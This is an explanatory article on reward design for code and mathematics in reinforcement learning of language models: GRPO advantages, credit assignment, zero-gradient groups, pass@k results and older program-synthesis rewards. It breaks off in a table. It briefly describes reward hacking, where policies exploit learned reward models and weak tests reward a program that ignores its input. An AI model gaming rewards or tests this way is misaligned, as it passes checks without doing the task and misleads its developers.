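# Rewards for code generation and mathematical reasoning, and the credit-assignment problem

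## What is a reward for code or mathematics, and what is credit assignment?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They later train it on tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. For code, it usually comes from running the code on test cases, and for a mathematics problem, from comparing the final answer with a known one.

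A solution can be thousands of tokens long, but the reward is often a single number for the whole solution. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens, steps or actions caused the result, so that training changes only those.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a programming exercise. The software samples several solutions from the model, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens, so the same prompt yields different solutions. A checker scores each solution, and an update changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the high-scoring solutions more likely. The next round often uses the same problems. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learning from worked examples normally takes one or two passes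 over the data, while reinforcement learning can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. When the model writes a single answer, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or the final state of the code.

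Rollouts vary widely in length. According to Zhang, a school-level word problem takes about 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. A coding agent is a model that works on software over many turns by reading files, running commands and editing code. In one set-up that Zhang cites, agents fixing real software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

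The checker evaluates a solution; many papers call it a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checkers' errors, distinguishes checkers that compare a final answer with a reference, checkers that execute the solution, and language models that act as judges. Lambert gives an example of each of the first two. In the first, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model writes its answer inside a box, and a few lines of code extract the answer and test whether it equals 77. In the second, a prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker calls the function with 0, 1 and 10 and compares the results with 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if every comparison holds and 0 otherwise. Some developers instead give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

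All of these are outcome rewards, which give one score to the finished solution. A process reward scores an individual step of the solution, such as one line of a derivation. A program can rarely judge a single line of informal reasoning, so process rewards often come from a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step.

### Why code and mathematics looked like the easy cases

For most things people ask of a language model, no program can decide whether the answer is good. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the reply means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, which scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then train the policy, the language model itself, to score well on those predictions.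 Because the reward only approximates human preferences, a policy optimized hard enough tends to find replies that score well without doing the task the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

A program's correctness, by contrast, depends on how it behaves when it runs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for programming tasks, therefore ranks execution as the most faithful source of reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler are available. Execution also takes relatively few resources, though its feedback is often sparse. Numerical answers to mathematics problems can be checked automatically too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check of this kind supplies the reward. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, were the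 first models to use it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the appeal of such checks to their low cost, the absence of human labelling, and a wide assumption that they are hard to game, which Gupta and Joshi dispute. Lambert's view is closer to that assumption, holding that learned reward models are rare in these domains because policies there resist over-optimization. The disagreement matters less than it seems for credit assignment, because even a check that nobody can game gives one result for the whole solution.

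### From a score to an update

The standard way to turn scores into a change in the model is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns with them. The left-hand side is the direction to move the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. On the right, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives token $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token was than expected. The sum runs over all tokens of a rollout, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts, which training estimates from a handful of samples. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely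 and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The checker's score enters this formula only through $A_t$. Assigning credit therefore comes down to choosing a good number for each token.

In theory, a natural measure of a token's credit is its advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the average reward the policy would go on to receive from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average once it has added token $a$. The advantage is therefore the change the token makes to the attempt's expected reward. Subtracting $V(s)$ makes the update less noisy. It doesn't change the update's average direction, because the token probabilities in any state sum to one, so an equal push on every possible token cancels out. Many researchers treat the advantage as the measure of credit, but *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that "credit" has no formal definition,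 which leaves no definite standard for testing such measures. Zhang similarly points out that the credit due to a step depends on which alternative step it is compared with, and on how the attempt would have continued afterwards.

In practice nobody knows $V(s)$. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate it at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), objects that this second model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO dispenses with it. The software samples a group of $G$ rollouts on one prompt, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes for rollout $i$

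$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. With outcome rewards, every token in rollout $i$ then receives this same $A_i$.

Take eight attempts at one problem, of which two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token of a correct attempt gets the first number and every token of a wrong attempt gets the second. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

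| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each token in a correct attempt | Advantage of each token in a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

A rare success earns a large advantage, and a rare failure a large penalty. When all eight attempts get the same score there is nothing to compare, and the group has no effect on the policy. (Implementations put a small floor or constant in the denominator so that the division still works.)

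*OR Else* (2026) mentions that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it changes the figures in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. A variant known as Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation altogether, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, a bias that may still be worth having when a hard question yields its first correct answer. In all these versions, every token in a rollout shares one number, which is what matters for credit assignment.

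### One wrong line

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and one of the six wrong attempts reads:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function works on 3, 9 and 4, but given −5 and −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list. The second line is wrong because it should start from the first number in the list, not from zero. The other five lines are correct. A test with negative numbers fails, so the reward is 0 and GRPO assigns −0.58 to every token. The score therefore does not distinguish the faulty line from the correct ones, such as the loop, the comparison and the return statement. The changes in probability still vary somewhat because the gradient term differs from token to token.

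The theoretical advantage, by contrast, differs between lines. If we assume for simplicity that the policy always writes the other lines correctly, and that it starts from the first number in a quarter of its attempts and from zero in the rest, the chance of success before the second line is 0.25. Writing `best = 0` lowers it to 0, so that line has an advantage of −0.25. The other lines don't change the chance of success, so each has an advantage of 0. GRPO without the standard deviation gives every line −0.25, which is correct for the second line but blames the other five too much.

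Undeserved credit and blame tend to cancel over many rollouts. If all eight attempts open with the same first line, that line receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which sums to zero. The faulty line appears only in failures, so it is only penalized. This is why a model can learn from such a blunt rule, and Zhang accepts that the rule works reasonably well on shorter rollouts. But the cancelling happens only on average. If one of the six wrong attempts also included a sensible check for an empty list, and no other attempt did, that check would be penalized in this round with nothing to offset it.

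Local errors like this are common once a model can program reasonably well. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) trained a model with 6.7 billion weights on programming problems and sorted its attempts by type of failure. Roughly 35% of the attempts ran without crashing and had a structure comparable to a reference solution, but failed the tests because of a logic error, such as an incorrect condition or a misplaced update.

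An all-or-nothing score also hides differences between failed attempts. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes programs that read their input and compute a value from it but never print the result. A 0/1 reward gives such a program the same zero as one that cannot run because of a syntax error. Partial credit can separate the two, and it would give the `largest` function some reward for the tests it passes. But a partial-credit reward is still one number per program, and GRPO still applies it to every line.

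### A right verdict and well-placed credit

In the `largest` example, the tests correctly rejected a wrong program, but the penalty then fell on correct lines. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe unit tests as a reliable signal of correctness that applies to the entire program, not to the decisions that caused the failure.

The verdict can also be wrong. If the test suite had contained only positive numbers, it would have accepted the faulty function. This is a false positive, a wrong solution that the checker accepts. All eight attempts in the group would then have passed, every advantage would have been zero, and training would have done nothing to remove the bug. A false negative is a right solution that the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that compares answers as strings of characters and may therefore reject "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". If a student model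 had reasoned perfectly but its answer was rejected in this way, training would make each of its steps less likely, provided that some other attempt in the group had passed.

These two problems need different remedies. Better tests would catch the bug in `largest` every time but would still penalise the loop. A method that could trace a failure to the exact line would not help if the tests never caught the bug.

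In mathematics, whether the verdict is wrong or only the credit is misplaced can depend on the task. Suppose a model adding up the primes below 20 omits 2 and 7 and counts 9 as a prime. Its list is 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which still adds up to the correct answer, 77. If the task was to find the sum, the verdict is right but the credit is misplaced, because training reinforces counting 9 as a prime. If the task was to reason correctly, the verdict is wrong as well, and Gupta and Joshi would count the solution as a false positive.

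## Why is a single score at the end hard to learn from?

Even if the checker never makes a mistake, a single score for a whole solution is hard to learn from, for three reasons. Many groups of attempts produce no update, small error rates compound over a long solution until success is rare, and giving every token the same credit makes the update noisy.

### Groups with no gradient

As noted earlier, GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all pass. When the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance of such a group, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) states it, is

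$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For a success rate of 1% and 16 attempts, the second term is $0.99^{16}$, or about 0.85, and the first is negligible. So the model learns nothing from about 85% of the groups on that prompt, even though the software generates and checks 16 solutions for each group.

| Success rate | No gradient with 8 attempts | With 16 attempts | With 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
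| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 1% of the time. The hard prompts matter more, because the problems that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones that yield no signal (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

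Such groups can be the majority in a real run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that they made up 85% of groups at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that those with a larger share of all-failed problems tended to have lower relative performance (correlation −0.86). The correlation doesn't establish which causes which, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

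At a 1% success rate, about 93% of the 16-attempt groups that produce a gradient contain exactly one correct attempt. Every token in that attempt, including any odd phrasing or lucky mistake, gets an advantage of +3.87. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally why an update based on so few successes has a low signal-to-noise ratio.

### Small errors multiply

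If a solution needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. At 95% per step it is 0.6%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. This assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the solution, so a model that repairs its mistakes does better.

This multiplication makes empty groups more common. If a model is right 95% of the time at every step, 91% of its groups of 16 attempts at the 100-step task have no gradient. Multiplication also means that most of the steps penalized in a failed attempt are correct. At 99% reliability, a failed 100-step attempt contains 1.6 wrong steps on average, and GRPO penalizes the 98 or so correct steps as much as the wrong ones. Once training takes hold, though, a small gain per step greatly increases the success rate. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by about 60.

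### Equal credit is right on average but noisy

A toy case shows how much noise equal credit adds. Suppose a solution consists of $n+1$ choices, each an independent toss of a fair coin. If the first choice is heads, the solution is correct and earns a reward of 1. If it is tails, the solution is wrong and earns 0. The other $n$ choices don't affect the result, like variable names in a program. Each choice has its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of heads, which starts at zero.

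For a fair coin, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is +0.5 after heads and −0.5 after tails. The average reward is 0.5, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has −0.5. Equal credit multiplies each choice's gradient by the advantage of the whole attempt.

For the choice that decides success, the two numbers always have the same sign. Their product is 0.25 in every attempt, which pushes the policy towards heads. For an irrelevant choice the signs are unrelated, so the product is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half. Its average is zero, which is why equal credit points the right way on average. But an average over $N$ attempts typically misses zero by $0.25/\sqrt N$. The variances of the $n$ irrelevant choices add up, so the total length of the random part of the update is about

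$$\text{noise}=\sqrt{n\cdot\frac{0.25^2}{N}}=0.25\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}},\qquad\text{against a signal of }0.25.$$

With 10,000 irrelevant choices and 16 attempts, the noise is 6.25, or 25 times the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes 10,000 attempts, and reducing it to a tenth of that size takes a million. If training could give the irrelevant choices no credit, this noise would vanish and a single attempt would be enough to find the right direction.

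The toy case leaves out several features of real training. In a language model, all tokens share the same weights, so random pushes can reinforce or cancel each other. Several choices usually affect the reward, and they interact. GRPO also estimates the average reward from the group, whereas the toy case treats it as known. (Dividing by the standard deviation would double both signal and noise in the toy case, leaving their ratio unchanged.) Most importantly, few tokens are even choices between two options. A token to which the policy gives a 99% probability adds only about 4% as much variance as an even choice, so the effective $n$ is far smaller than the number of tokens.

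*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in real solutions, where each token's update includes credit that other tokens earned. Multiplying each token's credit by a random weight between 0 and 1 barely changed the average accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model on five mathematics benchmarks (51.1%, against 51.3% for plain GRPO). Weighting each token by how much the model's final answer shifted when that token was masked raised accuracy to 53.7%, but training took 4.2 times as long per token. The solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the noise in the credit seems tolerable at that length, though removing some of it still helps a little.

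Other experiments found larger gains. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved credit for successes towards tokens where the model's top two candidates had similar probabilities. A 2-billion-weight model gained 6.55 points on average over five runs. Scores rose by about 12 points on problems that GRPO solved some of the time and by under 3 on those it never solved, as expected if better-placed credit can't help when a group has no gradient. But the new models also wrote answers two to three times as long, and the experiments don't separate the effect of longer answers from that of better-placed credit. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the checker's verdict determines whether an attempt is reinforced or penalized, while a copy of the model given extra information, such as a verified solution,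 sets the size of each token's update. This method did better after 200 training steps than GRPO did after 400.

### What outcome rewards achieved anyway

Despite these difficulties, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is still the standard example of how much a model can learn from an outcome reward. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained from a base model with 671 billion weights, without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer (or passing the tests, for code) and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Neither part scored the reasoning itself, and the developers avoided learned reward models, including process reward models, because they had seen policies exploit them.

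R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, although no reward was given specifically for doing either.

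The arithmetic above helps explain why this worked. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts gives no gradient only about 7% of the time. The run also included about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps with 512 attempts each), over which a lot of noise can cancel. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model had substantial potential for reasoning, and that the base model's training text contained much mathematics and code as well as many answers written by OpenAI's models.

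R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The final R1 model therefore went through further stages of worked examples and reinforcement learning, some of it with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. Its AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%, while its rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 1444 to 2029. Software engineering improved less, and the developers say slow evaluations kept them from applying much reinforcement learning there.

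Researchers have looked for ways to assign credit more finely. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, and more than half are for agents, whose tasks take many turns.

### Remedies that leave the reward alone

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began as an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results with a 32-billion-weight model. Plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's own run on the same base model. One of the team's fixes, dynamic sampling, discards every group whose attempts all pass or all fail, since those groups give no gradient, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The team added it after the other fixes, and the score rose from 42% to 50%, but that gain doesn't measure what dynamic sampling would do on its own.

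The filter has drawbacks. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it discards groups only after spending the computation to generate them, whereas GRESO uses rewards from earlier passes over the data to predict which prompts to skip. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size the filter nearly always discards the hardest prompts, which biases training towards medium difficulty. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling used more computation without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare, but this is hard to reconcile with *DAPO*'s rule, which drops whole groups.

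*Reinforce-Ada* samples more attempts where success is rare. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 15% with 16 attempts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps *DAPO*'s filter and enlarges the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts. This increases the effect of each rare success on training, but presumably also amplifies whatever irrelevant choices came with it.

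Training can also order tasks by difficulty. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves an upper bound on GRPO's gradient that is highest when half the attempts succeed. This favours choosing prompts the model can solve about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. Which selection method is best is unclear. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports that earlier comparisons fixed the number of prompts per step and the learning rate, and that changing either can change which method looks better.

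Changing the choice of prompts or the sample size cannot create a gradient where the success rate is exactly zero. Partial credit for tests passed can break some ties between failed programs, but it changes the reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which computes advantages for tied groups from the policy's uncertainty at each token rather than from differences in results.

### New solutions or likelier ones?

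If training can only reinforce solutions that the model already samples, it might never teach anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

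Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in both mathematics and code. Trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@$k$ across the whole range of $k$.

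Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the code results, because a program must pass every test.

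*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training makes elementary steps reliable and so produces solutions the base model didn't have. This is plausible because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds about six times in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new solution depends on what "new" means, since the base model already gave it some probability but nobody would have found it by sampling.

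Results from 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues on plain outcome training. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, Cai and colleagues found that such training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, the method located the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applied ordinary GRPO. Because the teacher supplied information that the reward could not, the gain supports combining a small amount of distillation with subsequent reinforcement learning, but provides little evidence about what outcome rewards do alone.

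In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reported much the same crossover for a 4-billion-weight model on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

They also tested which tokens carried the improvement. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain, while inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. So although the reward had credited thousands of tokens equally, changing a small share of them reproduced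 most of the gain. This is roughly what we would expect if undeserved credit largely cancels out.

The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than the trained model. Its lead over the base model was similar, but the uncertainty interval for that comparison included zero. So some of what GRPO taught helped solve problems that the trained model couldn't solve by itself, and the drop in variety after training hid part of that benefit. Zhang and colleagues don't call these new reasoning paths, because 256 attempts can't show everything the base model can write.

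## How did earlier work reward programs?

Researchers rewarded models for working programs years before DeepSeek-R1. Their systems differed mainly in how they scored a program. Some gave partial credit for code that compiled or passed a few tests, and others compared the code with a reference solution. Recent recipes have largely gone back to scoring programs as pass or fail.

### Program synthesis in 2017 and 2018

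Program synthesis means producing a program from a description, or from examples of what the program should do. Researchers usually trained models to do this by imitation, making each token of a reference program more likely. This penalizes correct programs that differ from the reference. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, had this problem when they trained a model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A question about men over 18 needs one condition on age and one on gender. The conditions give the same result in either order, but imitation penalizes the order the reference doesn't use.

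Their training software therefore ran each query. The reward was −2 if the query was invalid, −1 if it ran but returned the wrong result, and +1 if the result was correct. The reward multiplied the update for every token in the conditions, while the model learned the other parts of the query by imitation. The share of test questions answered correctly rose from 57.1% to 59.4%. The best earlier system had reached 35.9%, so most of the progress came from changes to the model, such as building in the structure of SQL. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) cites later work that also found only a limited benefit from reinforcement learning on this task.

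Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer an agent around a grid. The model received five pairs of grids, each showing a starting state and the desired result, and had to write one program that worked for all five. The reward was 1 if the program worked on those five pairs and a sixth that the model had not seen, and 0 otherwise.

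The standard policy gradient reduced the model's accuracy from 71.9% after imitation to 68.4%. With 10,000 training examples instead of a million, accuracy fell from 12.6% to zero. Bunel and colleagues point out that a model trained by imitation tends to sample the same programs repeatedly, which makes the samples less informative. They instead listed the model's most probable programs, ran them all, and calculated the average reward over the list directly. This raised accuracy to 75.7%, and adding terms for variety and short running time raised it to 77.1%.

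With the first of these changes, the share of programs identical to the reference fell from 39.9% to 8.2%, so the model had moved towards other correct programs. It also lost some variety, as later models did. When a task counted as solved if any of a model's 50 most probable programs was correct, the imitation model solved 86.4% of the tasks and the rewarded model solved 83.5%.

Both of these rewards require a finished program. Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018), in *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, scored every line instead. Their programs were short lists of arithmetic instructions without loops or branches, so a computer could run an unfinished program and inspect the values in memory. After each line the reward was

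$$r=\frac{100}{5d+\ell}$$

where $d$ is the average relative distance between the values in memory and the target values, and $\ell$ is the number of lines so far. A correct three-line program earns 33.3. If its values are off by 100% on average, it earns 12.5. A neural network learned to predict the future reward of each possible next line, and a search extended the most promising partial program. With a limit of 20,000 proposed programs per task, this solved up to twice as many tasks as reinforcement learning without the search, and up to nine times as many as trying programs in order.

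This is a process reward that comes from execution, with no human labels. But it works only if a program's values get closer to the target as the program nears completion. A program that has to build up a large number before dividing it will look worse halfway through. The method also needs a language in which incomplete programs can run, which is usually not the case for an incomplete Python function.

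### A reward for each kind of failure

By 2022, researchers were applying reinforcement learning to pretrained language models that wrote Python from a description in English. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a model with 770 million weights on APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from programming websites with about 21 tests each. The reward depended on how far the program got:

| Result | Reward |
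|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run on the tests | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The software subtracted from this number the reward of the model's default program, the one it writes when it always picks the most probable token. If the default program crashes, a program that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, and training makes it more likely. If the default program passes, the same failure gets −1.3. The model can therefore learn from imperfect programs as long as they score higher than its default program.

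Le and colleagues also tried to place credit within the program, since a single stray space can stop otherwise correct Python code from compiling. They trained a critic, a smaller model that reads the problem and the program and predicts which of the four results will occur. To make this prediction, the critic pools its internal representations of all the tokens. To score one token, the software skips the pooling and makes a prediction from that token's representation alone. The probability it gives to the result that actually occurred becomes the token's weight $q_t$, and the update is

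$$\bigl(r(W)-r(W_b)\bigr)\sum_t q_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w_t\mid s_t)$$

where $W$ is the sampled program, $w_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $W_b$ is the default program. Suppose the program fails a test and the default passes, so the difference is −1.3. A token from which the critic predicts the failure with 90% probability gets −1.17, and one from which it predicts the failure with 20% probability gets −0.26. If the critic recognizes the faulty code, most of the blame falls there.

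However, the critic is trained only on labels for whole programs, so it need not learn to recognize faulty code. The weight measures how well a token predicts the result, and a harmless token after a fatal mistake may predict failure as well as the mistake does. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). When they took scores for single steps from a critic trained on whole programs, training often got worse, so they used their critic only to estimate the reward of the complete program.

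The results on the 5,000 APPS test problems were modest:

| Training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, the starting point | 2.00% |
| Further imitation | 1.50% |
| Rewards with equal credit for every token | 1.62% |
| Rewards with weights that fall steadily along the program | 1.64% |
| Rewards with the critic, without subtracting the default program's reward | 1.36% |
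| Rewards with the critic, the full method | 2.20% |

The critic beat equal credit by 0.58 percentage points, or 29 problems, but the full method solved only about ten more problems than the model it started from. The low score for equal credit doesn't show that equal credit does harm, because the full method combined rewards with further imitation, which on its own lowers the score.

### Comparing code with a reference

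A reward with four values still gives the same −0.3 to nearly every kind of wrong program. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, a system with a more detailed reward. It kept the four values and added two scores between 0 and 1, each measuring similarity to a reference program. The first compares syntax trees, which represent how expressions and statements nest inside one another. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the model's program. The second compares data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. In the `largest` function from earlier, the correct version takes the first value of `best` from `numbers`, while the faulty version sets it to zero and so lacks that link. PPOCoder also penalized the model at every token for drifting away from its pretrained version.

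The clearest gain was in compilation. Shojaee and colleagues trained a model to fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. They had no tests for this task, so the reward was +1 if the program compiled and −1 if it didn't, plus the two similarity scores. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, but the share that exactly matched the original code stayed at 42.6%. Training improved what the reward measured directly, but there is little sign that it made the completions more correct.

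On APPS, where tests were available, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of problems on the first attempt. The paper lists CodeRL at 1.71%, but the table above lists it at 2.20%, so it's unclear whether the extra terms helped there.

Because the reward adds the similarity terms to the test result, it can also rank an incorrect program above a correct one. A near-copy of the reference that fails a test but scores 0.95 on both comparisons gets −0.3 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.6. A correct program that takes a different approach and scores 0.2 on both gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. This brings back some of the problem that led Zhong and Bunel to run programs.

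*B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) kept the four rewards but changed how the model learned from them. Its model learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward after adding token $a$ in state $s$, and favours tokens with high values. Training adjusts each estimate towards the estimate one token later, so information about the final reward gradually spreads back through the program. In principle, this gives every token its own credit. The method can also learn from old attempts and human solutions, whereas the standard policy gradient needs fresh samples from the current policy. Because learning these values from scratch is very hard, *B-Coder* initialized them from the scores that a pretrained model gave to possible next tokens.

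Their model solved 2.30% of APPS problems at the first attempt, the highest score in their comparison. But they used the learned values to rank 256 programs per problem and submitted only the top one. The same ranking raised the score of CodeRL's programs by about 0.7 points, to roughly 2.1%. Much of the result therefore comes from the ranking, and there is only weak evidence that finer credit improved the training itself.

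### Partial credit for tests passed

Another way to distinguish between wrong programs is to count the tests they pass. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) included a reward of $-0.3+1.3s$, where $s$ is the share of tests passed. *RLTF* and the later StepCoder also used execution to assign credit to particular parts of a program. Gorinski and colleagues set the reward to −10 for a program that doesn't compile and made it proportional to $s^\eta$ for one that does. They chose this form because they thought partly correct functions should earn more than useless ones, and they typically wanted the first test passed to add the most reward, which requires $\eta$ below 1.

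Whether this helps depends on the tests. Suppose the suite for `largest` consists of ten lists. Three contain a positive number, and the other seven contain only negative numbers. In six of those seven, the largest number is −1. A program that ignores its input and returns −1 passes six tests. The nearly right program, which starts from zero instead of from the first number, passes only the three lists with a positive number. The scoring rules compare as follows, with $\eta=0.5$ in the last row:

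| Scoring rule | Returns −1 (6 of 10) | Nearly right (3 of 10) | Correct (10 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four values | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1 |
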